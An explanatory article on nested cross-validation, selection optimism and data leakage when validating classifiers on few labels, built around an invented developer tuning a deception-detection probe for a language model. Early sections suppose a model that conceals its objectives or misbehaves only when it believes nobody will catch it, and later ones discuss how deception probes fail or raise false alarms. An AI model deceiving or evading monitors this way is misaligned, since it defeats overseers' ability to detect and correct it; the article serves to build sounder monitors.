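# Validating classifiers trained on small labelled datasets: nested cross-validation and optimistic performance estimates

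## What a test score from a few labelled examples estimates

Nested cross-validation estimates how well a classifier will perform on new data when the same small set of labelled examples must be used both to choose the classifier's settings and to test the result. It is one of several statistical techniques that get more use out of scarce data by splitting them repeatedly. Biomedical researchers use these techniques when they have few patients. AI safety researchers have a similar shortage when they build detectors for rare unsafe behaviour in language models. It helps to know what a test score estimates before correcting the score, but statisticians have disagreed about this.

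### Classifiers, probes and scarce labels

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. A spam filter, for example, gives each email a score and sends it to the junk folder if the score passes a threshold. A learning algorithm builds such a rule from labelled examples, which are cases whose correct class has already been recorded. The examples used to build the rule are the training data. Test data are other labelled examples, kept out of training, on which the developer compares the classifier's answers with the recorded ones.

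The training and test data have to be separate because a flexible rule can memorise the examples it was fitted to. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, warns that scoring a classifier on its own training data gives a very optimistic result, since the score doesn't show whether the rule will work on unseen cases. Statisticians call the gap between training error and test error "optimism", a term that *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) traces to a 1986 paper by Bradley Efron. The fitted rule partly reflects random noise in the training data, so scoring it on the same data makes the fit look better than it is.

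A probe is a small classifier applied to a language model's internal representations instead of its output. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe combines the activations for a whole text into one list, for example by averaging over tokens, then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, motivate probes by noting that a model might conceal its objectives, in which case monitoring only its output could miss the problem.

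They also say that such a probe would have to learn from many transcripts of ordinary behaviour, which accumulate with normal use of the model, and a handful of verified cases of misbehaviour, perhaps one to three. They suggest that cases may be scarce because developers have succeeded in training the unsafe behaviour away. Alternatively, the model may be misaligned but misbehave only rarely, or only when it believes that nobody will catch it.

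Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling a transcript as strategic deception means making a claim about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. A suspicious transcript is therefore not enough for a positive label, because a false statement might instead be a trained reflex, role-play that the prompt invited, or an honest answer from a model whose prompt had changed its beliefs. They argue that researchers currently lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector.

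This kind of scarcity affects testing first. In their main experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the probes' settings in advance and kept no separate data for choosing them, reasoning that a developer with only a handful of positives could not spare any. They could still measure how well the probes worked because their stand-in tasks (spam, and a benchmark of honesty under pressure) have plenty of positives. A developer working with real cases would not have extra positives for testing.

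### An invented example

The example used throughout is invented. A developer wants a probe that detects deception in transcripts of a language model at work. She has 60 transcripts from 15 scenarios, four from each. In ten scenarios, the model deceived in two transcripts and was honest in the other two. In the remaining five, it was honest in all four. That makes 20 positive (deceptive) examples and 40 negative (honest) ones.

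She does not know which of the model's 30 layers to read, or which of four penalty strengths to use. The penalty keeps the probe's weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise in the training data. Each combination of layer and penalty strength is one configuration, so she has 30 × 4 = 120 candidates. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar search, with probes at every layer of each model, four penalty values and three-fold cross-validation, and reports results for the best layer.

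We start with the case where the developer evaluates only one configuration. If she set aside a third of her transcripts as test data, a common choice, she would have about 13 positives left for training and 7 for testing. K-fold cross-validation wastes less data. She divides the transcripts into, say, five folds of 12, each with four deceptive and eight honest transcripts. She trains a probe on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeats this until every fold has been the test set, and averages the five scores. Each transcript is used once for testing and four times for training.

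The developer then trains a sixth probe on all 60 transcripts and uses that one instead of the first five. It has no test score of its own because she has no unused transcripts to test it on.

Her score could be the AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, write it as an average over pairs. Each pair consists of one positive and one negative, and it contributes 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise:

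AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. The developer's transcripts form 20 × 40 = 800 pairs, but ordinary five-fold cross-validation compares only transcripts in the same fold, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 pairs per fold and 160 in all. Each deceptive transcript is in eight of these pairs, so moving one from the top of its fold's ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.05.

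AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but an alarm needs one. At a given threshold, recall is the share of positives that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. AUROC is calculated from every pair of a positive and a negative, including the many easy negatives that score well below the threshold, while recall at a strict threshold depends on the few negatives with the highest scores.

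### The probe in hand, the procedure and deployment

Suppose the developer could test her sixth probe on unlimited fresh transcripts from the same source as her 60. Its error on them would be the error of that particular trained classifier. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, write this error as Err_XY, where X and Y are the features and labels in the classifier's training data.

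Had she collected a different 60 transcripts in the same way, the same training procedure would have produced a different probe with a different error. The average over all the datasets of that size that she might have collected is the average error of the training procedure:

Err = E[Err_XY]

Someone about to switch on one particular probe cares about Err_XY. Someone comparing two ways of building probes cares about Err.

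The probe's deployment error is its average error on the cases it will process in use, which may come from a different source than the labelled examples. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) define a classifier's risk this way in *Model validation in machine learning* and add that held-out data estimate it only to the extent that they resemble draws from the deployment population.

Bates and colleagues argue that cross-validation estimates Err better than it estimates Err_XY, even though the developer runs it on the same data that produced her classifier. Their theorem covers linear regression fitted by least squares, with squared-error loss and outcomes that follow a linear model with Gaussian noise of constant variance. In that case, given the features, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error.

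The true error of the fitted model depends on the data only through the model's coefficients. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted outcomes, because adding any linear function of the features to the outcomes shifts every refitted model by that same function and leaves the held-out errors unchanged. In the Gaussian linear model, the coefficients and residuals are independent, so the true error and the cross-validated error are independent too.

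If two teams have identical features and their outcomes differ only in noise, the first team could estimate its own model's error, Err_XY, at least as well from the second team's cross-validation result as from its own. Cross-validation could in principle track the part of the variation in Err_XY that comes from the features, but Bates and colleagues show that this part shrinks much faster than the part due to noise. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples n, the variance due to the features falls as 1/n² and the variance due to noise as 1/n, so the correlation between the cross-validated error and Err_XY goes to zero as n grows.

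The theorem does not cover probes. A probe is usually a penalised logistic regression that predicts a class, and it has far more features than its few dozen examples, whereas the proof needs more examples than features. For logistic regression, Bates and colleagues report only simulations. In these, the correlation was small but larger than under least squares, and cross-validation was only slightly more precise for Err than for Err_XY. Adding a penalty also raised the correlation, to as much as 0.15 with ridge regression, the least-squares counterpart of a penalised probe. That is still weak, since it accounts for about 2% of the variance. In the simulated setting most like a probe, with 90 examples and 1,000 features, error ranges computed from cross-validation missed Err and Err_XY about equally often.

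For probes, it is plausible but unproven that cross-validation reveals little about whether a particular classifier is better or worse than average. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, also treat cross-validation as evaluating a "modeling strategy" rather than a single model. In their simulations, however, when the test set was small, the average over many random splits came closer to a given model's true error than a direct test of that model did, because the direct test was so noisy. Combining the two can help a little more. In one setting with bicycle-rental data, with 80 records for training and 220 for testing, the typical estimation error was 2,050 for the direct test, 2,040 for cross-validation and 1,925 for the combination.

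None of these calculations can estimate the error in deployment, because every fold comes from the same collection of data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated truthful responses almost perfectly from lies that the model told under instruction, but barely at all from lies that it told unprompted. If the developer's 20 positives all came from instructed deception, her cross-validated AUROC could be excellent, and accurate for that kind of deception, while the probe was nearly useless against unprompted lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes also pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on responses with no deception in them, even in straightforward scenarios.

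### Bias and variance of the score

A test score can be inaccurate because of bias or variance. Bias is the score's average error over many repetitions of the whole study with new data. Variance measures how far the score scatters around its own average across those repetitions. Both terms also describe classifiers, and Baygin and colleagues warn against mixing the two usages, because a very stable classifier can have a very unstable test score if the test set is small.

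Hawkins and colleagues measured the difference in a 2003 experiment, which Raschka reports. They repeatedly took 100 examples from a dataset of 469, fitted ridge regressions, and compared the estimated R² (the share of variation that the model explains) with the true value. Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every fold is a single example, underestimated R² by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149. It had almost no bias, but a typical run was still off by about 0.15. A separate test set of ten examples underestimated R² by 0.123 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.504.

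Cross-validation is slightly biased against the classifier. O'Connell and Speiser state that it estimates the expected performance of a model fitted to the smaller training folds. The invented developer trains each of her five cross-validation probes on 48 transcripts (16 positive), but trains the probe she will use on 60 (20 positive). More data usually improve a classifier, so the cross-validated error tends to be slightly too high. In Bates and colleagues' simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, the average true error was 41.3% and the cross-validated error was 41.8%. With correlated features, the figures were 25.6% and 27.5%.

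The variance is harder to reduce. O'Connell and Speiser divide it into a part that comes from the random assignment of examples to folds and a part that comes from the sample itself. Repeating cross-validation with reshuffled folds averages away the first part but not the second, which a developer with 20 positives can reduce only by finding more positives.

Bias does little harm if the developer only wants to rank models. In Raschka's example, three models have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. Subtracting ten percentage points from each leaves the order unchanged, although 65% would be a poor estimate of the best model's accuracy. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) distinguishes between using cross-validation to estimate the error of a model chosen independently of the cross-validation scores and using it to pick the model with the best score. If the developer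 cross-validates all 120 configurations and reports the highest AUROC as the performance of the configuration she keeps, she uses the same scores for both purposes, and her figure will tend to be too high.

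## Where the optimism comes from

Suppose none of the developer's 120 configurations can detect deception, so each has a true AUROC of 0.5. Their cross-validated scores will still differ by chance, and if she picks the configuration with the highest score, she is picking the luckiest one. Selection optimism is the amount by which that score exceeds the configuration's true performance. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) use an older name for this effect in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. It also arises when researchers single out the most successful of several medical treatments.

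### The best of several noisy scores

Write the true AUROC of configuration i as μ_i and its cross-validated score as m_i, and assume that each score is right on average, so that E[m_i] = μ_i. In every dataset, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular configuration. Its average over many datasets is therefore at least as high as any particular configuration's average, including that of the truly best one:

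E[max(m_1, …, m_M)] ≥ max(μ_1, …, μ_M)

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, derive the same result from Jensen's inequality. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if a truly best configuration ranks first, alone or tied, in every dataset. Otherwise the top-ranked configuration changes from one dataset to the next, and noise tends to have raised its estimated performance.

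The gap between the winner's score and the best configuration's true accuracy understates the developer's error, since the configuration she picks may not be the best one. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured both parts of the error. They tested one language model in eight configurations, varying the prompt and the randomness of its output, and repeatedly picked the one that scored highest on 64 questions drawn from a pool of 4,000. On average, the winner's score was 3.09 percentage points above the best configuration's true accuracy, and the winner's true accuracy was 0.44 points below the best configuration's. The winner's score therefore overstated its own accuracy by about 3.5 points.

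According to Tsamardinos and colleagues, the size of the bias depends on the number of configurations, the correlation between their performances, the sample size, and how far the best configuration is ahead of the rest. If one configuration is far ahead, it is selected almost every time despite chance variation in the scores, so the bias is small. The bias is largest when all the configurations have the same true performance.

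### The best of 120 useless probes

For a useless classifier with no tied scores, the standard error of the AUROC depends only on the number of positives P and negatives N:

standard error = √[(P + N + 1) / (12 × P × N)]

With 20 positives and 40 negatives, this is √(61/9,600), or about 0.080. The formula assumes that one fixed rule ranks all 60 transcripts, but the developer averages over five folds. That would give 0.082 if the folds were independent, so the simpler figure is close enough. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses the approximation 1/√(3n) for a test set of n texts. That gives 0.075 for 60 texts, which is about right when the two classes are the same size.

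A single useless probe would therefore score between 0.42 and 0.58 about two times in three. The highest of 120 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.57 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 120 useless probes should score about 0.5 + 2.57 × 0.0797, or 0.70, which many readers would take for a weak but real signal.

The developer's scores would not be independent, however, because she tests every configuration on the same transcripts. A deceptive transcript that looks honest at layer 14 probably looks honest at layer 15 too. The noise in each score therefore has a part shared by all configurations and a part specific to that configuration. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so choosing the highest score does not select for it. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the specific part is √(1 − ρ) times the total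 standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.45, and the expected best score falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

More labels help as well. With 200 positives and 400 negatives, the standard error is 0.025, and the best of 120 independent useless probes should score about 0.56. The same calculation for other numbers of configurations gives these expected best AUROCs:

| Configurations tried | 60 transcripts, independent scores | 60 transcripts, scores correlated at 0.8 | 600 transcripts, independent scores |
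|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 120 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 480 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The optimism grows quickly over the first few configurations and slowly after that. Going from 1 to 10 configurations adds more optimism than going from 30 to 480, so halving a large grid reduces it very little. The last row is a realistic size for a probe search. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested, one for each of 80 layers on each of six training datasets. The researchers picked the best layer for each dataset by its AUROC on one test, then ran further tests on the six selected probes.

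This idealised calculation assumes normally distributed noise, equal correlation between every pair of configurations, and no configuration that works. In practice, neighbouring layers will correlate more than distant ones, and the best score will be less optimistic if the search includes a good layer. So the developer should not subtract 0.20 or 0.09 from her score. She can conclude only that an AUROC of 0.65 from a search of this size is weak evidence that the probe works at all.

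Bounds that hold for any noise distribution are too loose to be much help here. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that, when no two scores correlate negatively, the expected maximum of the noise across M scores is at most (M − 1)/M × √V, where V is the sum of the scores' variances. For four configurations like the developer's, this bound is 0.12, while the expected maximum for independent normal noise is 0.08. For 120 configurations the bound is 0.87, although no AUROC can exceed chance by more than 0.5. They note that their bounds are very conservative when there are many candidates.

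### How much real configurations share

The developer's optimism depends heavily on the correlation, and 0.8 was only an assumption. Viakhirev and colleagues compared two ways of spending 64 test questions on eight candidates. The winner's score was 3.09 points too high relative to the best candidate when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.87 points too high when each answered its own eight. Smaller tests alone would make each score about 2.8 times as noisy. The rest of the sixfold difference arises because the candidates no longer share noise and weaker candidates win more often. Cross-validating every candidate on the same folds is like the first design, which helps the developer.

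Measurements on real layers vary a good deal. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that in each model tested, the three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, so it hardly mattered which one the researchers reported. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the researchers probed twelve layers per model and compared the best layer's accuracy with the accuracy they got by choosing the layer on other folds. The average difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task.

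The effect was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak score by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in one of them. In nine of the 36, it also reversed the study's conclusion. An intermediate layer had appeared to beat the model's final output, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the final output.

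### Experiments on data with no signal

Researchers can measure the whole effect by running a search on data with no signal. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, did this for gene-expression studies, which then typically had a few dozen patients and thousands of genes. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features of random noise, so the true error of any classifier was 50%.

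They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error for each. Shrunken centroids, which assign a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, had one setting to tune, which controls how many genes are used. The support vector machine had two, which they tuned over a wide grid. They also selected its three most promising genes separately within each fold, so that the held-out samples could not influence the selection. They then trained each classifier with its best settings on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

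| Classifier | Mean reported error | Mean true error | Datasets with reported error below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

The last figure is 22.2% in the paper's results table but 38% in its abstract. The table's figure fits better with the paper's other results, since the reported error was more than 20 points too low in only 25.3% of the datasets. By that figure, roughly one search in five produced what looked like a useful classifier from noise.

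Varma and Simon explain the bias with a simple case. If K settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, the chance that the lowest estimate is below the true error is 1 − (1/2)^K. For five settings, that is 97%. This assumes the estimates are independent, which theirs were not. If the cross-validated error varied like the share of heads in 40 coin flips, its standard deviation would be 7.9 points, and the shrunken-centroids bias of 12.2 points would be about what one would expect from picking the lowest of ten independent estimates. The support vector machine's bias of 8.3 points would correspond to picking the lowest of about four. Cross-validated errors probably vary more than coin flips, so the actual numbers may be smaller. Even so, this selection was enough to make classifiers trained on noise look useful. When Varma and Simon repeated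 the tuning inside an outer loop of cross-validation, nearly all of the bias disappeared.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, asked whether this kind of error could explain why smaller studies reported higher accuracy. They collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, with a median sample size of 80. Although classifiers should do better with more data, reported accuracy tended to fall as sample size increased. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so it accounted for 49% of the variance in reported accuracy.

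That correlation cannot show what caused the pattern. Journals may be less likely to publish small studies with poor results, and small studies may recruit more uniform participants. Vabalas and colleagues therefore ran simulations to see whether faulty validation alone could produce the pattern. They generated noise datasets with 50 features and 20 to 1,000 samples, and trained a support vector machine and a logistic regression on them. When they selected features and tuned settings on all the data before cross-validating, the reported accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in the smallest datasets and remained at 1,000 samples. With a separate test set or nested cross-validation, accuracy stayed near 50% at every size.

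The simulations show that faulty validation alone can produce the pattern, but not how many of the 55 studies made the mistake. Vabalas and colleagues also found that the bias was smaller when the data contained a real signal, but it could still be severe. With ten informative features out of 50, the faulty method often gave perfect accuracy for datasets of fewer than 60 samples, whereas the sound methods levelled off at about 77% even with some 700 samples.

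### When the search makes the classifier worse

Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that the search can harm the classifier as well as inflate its score. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known source, so that they could compute the true error. For each dataset, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validated error.

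On average, the cross-validated error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because by then the search was fitting the settings to chance features of the 64 examples. A classifier overfits in the same way when it is trained for too long. That ordinary overfitting shows up in the cross-validated error, but this overfitting did not, because the search was minimising that same error.

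A more flexible search can therefore end with a worse classifier. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the same method on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has two settings to tune. The flexible version has a separate scale for every input feature and includes the simple version as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version scored better on the cross-validation criterion (37.0 against 42.6, lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

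Prompt tuning has the same problem. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines programs that rewrite a language model's instructions and keep a rewrite if it raises the score on a fixed set of tasks. For one run with 20 evaluations on 50 mathematics problems, the researchers estimated that the best of 20 useless rewrites would typically appear to gain 6.2 points. In another run, the program accepted a single edit, which raised the selection score by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2.

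Optimism also distorts comparisons between methods, because it inflates some methods' scores more than others. Cawley and Talbot examined a shortcut used in published benchmark studies, where researchers tuned on the first five splits of the data and reused the median settings for all the others. On five of the 13 datasets, the shortcut significantly favoured one of two classifiers over the other. The developer in the example could make a similar mistake by comparing the best of her 120 probes with a single untuned baseline, such as asking another model whether the transcript is deceptive. If both were useless, the baseline would score about 0.50 on average and the probe about 0.70, under the calculation that assumes independence.

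### Other ways for test data to leak in

Searching over layers and penalties is easy to recognise as tuning, and the developer can at least count the configurations she tried. The test labels can also influence the classifier through steps that don't look like tuning.

Choosing features using all the data is probably the most damaging mistake. Suppose a layer has 4,000 activation values, none related to deception, and the developer keeps the one that best separates her 60 transcripts in either direction. If the values were independent, the one she kept would have an AUROC of about 0.80 on those transcripts. Cross-validation would report roughly the same figure, because she chose the value for its fit to all 60 labels, including those in the test fold. Varma and Simon cite earlier gene-expression research in which this mistake produced error estimates close to zero on data with no difference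 between the classes.

Vabalas and colleagues tested the leak through feature selection separately from the leak through tuning. When they selected features on all the noise data but tuned properly, both classifiers' accuracy was significantly above chance at every sample size. When they selected features properly but tuned on all the data, the support vector machine's accuracy was significantly above chance at 56% of sample sizes, and the logistic regression's at only one sample size. They caution that tuning could matter more in studies that rely less on feature selection. Most probes use every activation value in a layer, so the choice of layer may matter more for them. A developer who first selects a promising few from thousands of values is much closer to the case Vabalas and colleagues simulated.

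Preprocessing fitted on all the data is another possible leak. A developer might rescale every activation by its mean and spread over all 60 transcripts, or remove outliers before making the folds. Vabalas and colleagues name normalisation and outlier removal as possible sources of bias but did not test them. Rescaling does not use the labels, so its effect is likely to be much smaller than that of feature selection. Removing outliers is riskier if the developer decides which transcripts are odd after seeing how the probe scores them. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is cautious even about unlabelled test data. One of its methods for choosing between saved versions of a model uses the test prompts without their labels, and the paper still evaluates the method's choices on separate prompts. Computing the rescaling from the training folds alone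 takes the developer almost no extra work.

The alarm threshold is a setting too, and developers often choose it last, on the test scores. If the developer wants a false-positive rate of 5%, she can set the threshold at the third-highest score among her 40 honest transcripts and flag anything above it, which gives two false alarms, or 5%. If the probe is fixed and new honest transcripts come from the same source, the expected false-positive rate is 3/41, or 7.3%. If she uses the highest honest score instead, she will report no false alarms, but the expected rate is 1/41, or 2.4%. Both reported rates are optimistic because she measured them on the same transcripts she used to set the threshold.

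The hardest leak to trace comes through the analyst's memory of earlier results. Before settling on her grid, the developer may have tried two ways of averaging over tokens, three definitions of deception and two ways of cutting up the transcripts, and kept the combination that worked best. Her write-up would mention only the final 120 configurations, although she had searched 12 versions of that grid, or 1,440 configurations in total. The best of 1,440 independent useless probes would score about 0.77.

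Cawley and Talbot measured a mild version of this, in which researchers tune once on all the data in a "preliminary study" and then cross-validate with the settings fixed. The reported error was too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and significantly so on 11. They tuned only two settings, and most of the datasets had several hundred examples, so these results are little guide to how large the bias would be after weeks of informal trials on 60 transcripts. Information also leaks when transcripts from the same scenario fall on both sides of a split, even if the developer makes no choices.

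### Selected scores beside held-out scores

Two papers from 2026 allow a direct comparison on real data. In *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS*, Pagés Navarrete (2026) trained a neural network to recognise planets from the dimming of their stars. He had 364 labelled light curves, 111 from planets and 253 from false positives, and started from a network already trained on simulated data. He selected only the stopping point for training, within a limit of 40 passes through the data.

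Two protocols were run on the same five folds. The flat protocol used the test fold both to choose the stopping point and to score the model, and its mean AUROC was 0.841. The nested protocol used a separate part of the training data to choose the stopping point and used the test fold once, and its mean was 0.801. The flat score was higher in every fold, by 0.005 to 0.061.

The difference of 0.040 is large for such a minor choice, since a network changes little from one pass to the next and the candidates must have been highly correlated. Two features of the design may have enlarged it. The nested protocol set aside a fifth of its training data for choosing the stopping point, which may have made its networks slightly worse. The flat protocol also chose a separate stopping point for each fold, which allows more optimism than choosing one configuration for all five. On the other hand, each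 test fold held about 22 planets and 51 false positives, close to the size of the developer's whole dataset, and she has more to choose than a stopping point.

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) made a comparison closer to the developer's search. He trained probes on five language models to distinguish vulnerable Python functions from their repaired versions. For each model, he searched over layers, four ways of combining tokens and three penalty strengths, and kept the configuration with the highest cross-validated AUROC. He then tested each selected configuration on 152 held-out samples from other software projects.

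| Model | Selected cross-validated AUROC | Held-out AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.841 | 0.846 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.838 | 0.821 | −0.017 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.831 | 0.844 | +0.013 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.846 | 0.771 | −0.075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.846 | 0.787 | −0.059 |

The scores fell by 0.027 on average, but two of the five rose. If half of the held-out samples were vulnerable, each held-out AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.036, so only the fall for Devstral-Small is as large as two standard errors. All five probes were also tested on the same 152 samples, so an unusually hard or easy set could have moved several scores together. Wiryadi did not set out to measure selection optimism, and his results are compatible with anything from almost none to several hundredths.

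The five probes' cross-validated scores span only 0.015, but their held-out scores span 0.075. The two probes with the highest cross-validated scores had the lowest held-out scores, so a developer who picked the probe with the highest cross-validated AUROC would have chosen one of the two worst. Selection optimism would produce this pattern if chance had raised the cross-validated scores of the selected configurations more for those two probes than for the others, but five probes are too few to tell.

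## Deciding what to hold out together

Before the developer tries any layer, she has to decide which transcripts must stay in the same fold. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give the rule for medical data that test cases should be as new to the classifier as the cases it will process in use. A model that will diagnose new patients therefore needs to be tested on patients who are absent from the training data, even if each patient contributed dozens of recordings. The developer's equivalent of a patient could be a prompt, a scenario or a whole dataset. Examples that share an origin and must stay in one fold are called a group.

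### Which claim each split supports

The choice of group determines what the developer can claim from a good score.

| Kept together in one fold | New in the test fold | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each transcript goes in separately) | Another run of a known scenario | The probe works on further runs of the same 15 scenarios |
| A matched pair, or all samples from one prompt | A prompt | It works on new prompts within those scenarios |
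| A scenario | A situation | It works on new scenarios written in the same way |
| A dataset | A source, with its own format and labelling rules | It works on data from other sources of a similar kind |
| A type of behaviour | A kind of deception absent from training | It works on some kinds of deception for which she has no examples |

She wants the probe to work in situations she hasn't thought of, so she should hold out at least whole scenarios. A stricter split is not always better, though. If the monitor will be used only on the same 15 automated workflows, splitting by transcript matches how it will be used, and holding out scenarios would underestimate its performance.

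Reshuffling the folds and repeating the validation doesn't help if the same person's records are still split between the training and test sets. Baygin and colleagues point out that the scores may agree closely across repetitions because this overlap is present every time. Such agreement doesn't show how well the classifier would perform on new people.

### How a probe can recognise the source

Suppose the developer splits her transcripts at random into five folds, each with four deceptive and eight honest ones. About 99.5% of test transcripts would then come from the same scenario as at least one training transcript. Transcripts from one scenario have the same names, documents and task, all of which affect the activations, so a probe can learn to recognise the scenario.

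A probe that has learned only to recognise scenarios gives a high score to any transcript from a scenario with deception in the training folds, and a low score to the rest. Under the random split, its expected AUROC is about 0.68, because most deceptive transcripts outrank the honest ones from the five scenarios without deception. If five scenarios had been wholly deceptive and the other ten wholly honest, its AUROC would be almost 1.0. When scenarios stay together, its AUROC is 0.50 in both cases, because no test scenario appears in its training data.

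The developer can keep each scenario within a single fold without unbalancing her folds. She puts three scenarios in each fold, two from the ten that contain some deception and one from the five that contain none. Each fold then has four positives and eight negatives, as before.

Near-duplicates and paraphrases cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a test transcript differs from a training transcript by only a few words, classifying it correctly mainly shows that the probe fitted the training transcript. Samples from the same prompt also have the prompt text in common, and they often share a label because the prompt provoked the behaviour.

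Splitting contrastive pairs across folds has a less predictable effect. The two texts in a pair are almost identical but have opposite labels, such as one question asked with and without an instruction to lie. If only the deceptive text is in training, the honest text in the test fold resembles a known deceptive example, which lowers the score. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, studied whether a model's activations reveal that a question cannot be answered. On minimally edited pairs of mathematics problems, a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.24, far below chance. Split pairs would explain this, although the paper does not discuss it. Each pair should stay in the same fold, along with every sample drawn from either text.

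On real data, the effect of splitting groups varies. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that splitting a leukaemia-detection dataset by image instead of by patient raised the AUROC by 0.039 for both classifiers tested, in one case from 0.880 to 0.920. Both classifiers used fixed image features, much as a probe uses fixed activations.

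*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits detectors for rule violations. In its data, 68% of test cases came from a rule that also appeared in training. Removing those cases barely changed the overall AUROC (0.962 against 0.956), but in one domain the AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 of that domain's 200 test cases remained, so the lower figure has a standard error of about 0.09. Leakage could explain the fall, but so could noise, since this was the worst of 19 comparisons. Shared origins don't always inflate a score, but a developer can't know whether they did without testing on cases that don't share them.

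### Holding out whole datasets

Groups within one dataset can still share a misleading cue. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a reply to Saeb and colleagues, M. A. Little argues that splitting by subject leaves an important problem unsolved. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes such a cue in a benchmark for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. A classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and compression settings, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation on the training images. On the official test images it scored 0.496, which is chance level. Grouping by patient would probably not have exposed the shortcut, because the file properties were associated with the diagnosis across the whole training set.

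Kamiński and colleagues found something similar in conversations. They trained probes to detect the turns at which a user had not yet given enough information for the model to answer. They kept each of 423 conversations in one fold, and the probes had AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935. But a turn's relative position in its conversation had an AUROC of 0.934 on its own. The folds were sound, but position was related to the label in the same way in every conversation, so keeping conversations whole did not remove its effect.

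Leave-one-dataset-out testing can expose cues specific to one source. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this to probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on the datasets' official test splits, and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models, the difference in AUROC between five-fold and leave-one-dataset-out testing ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

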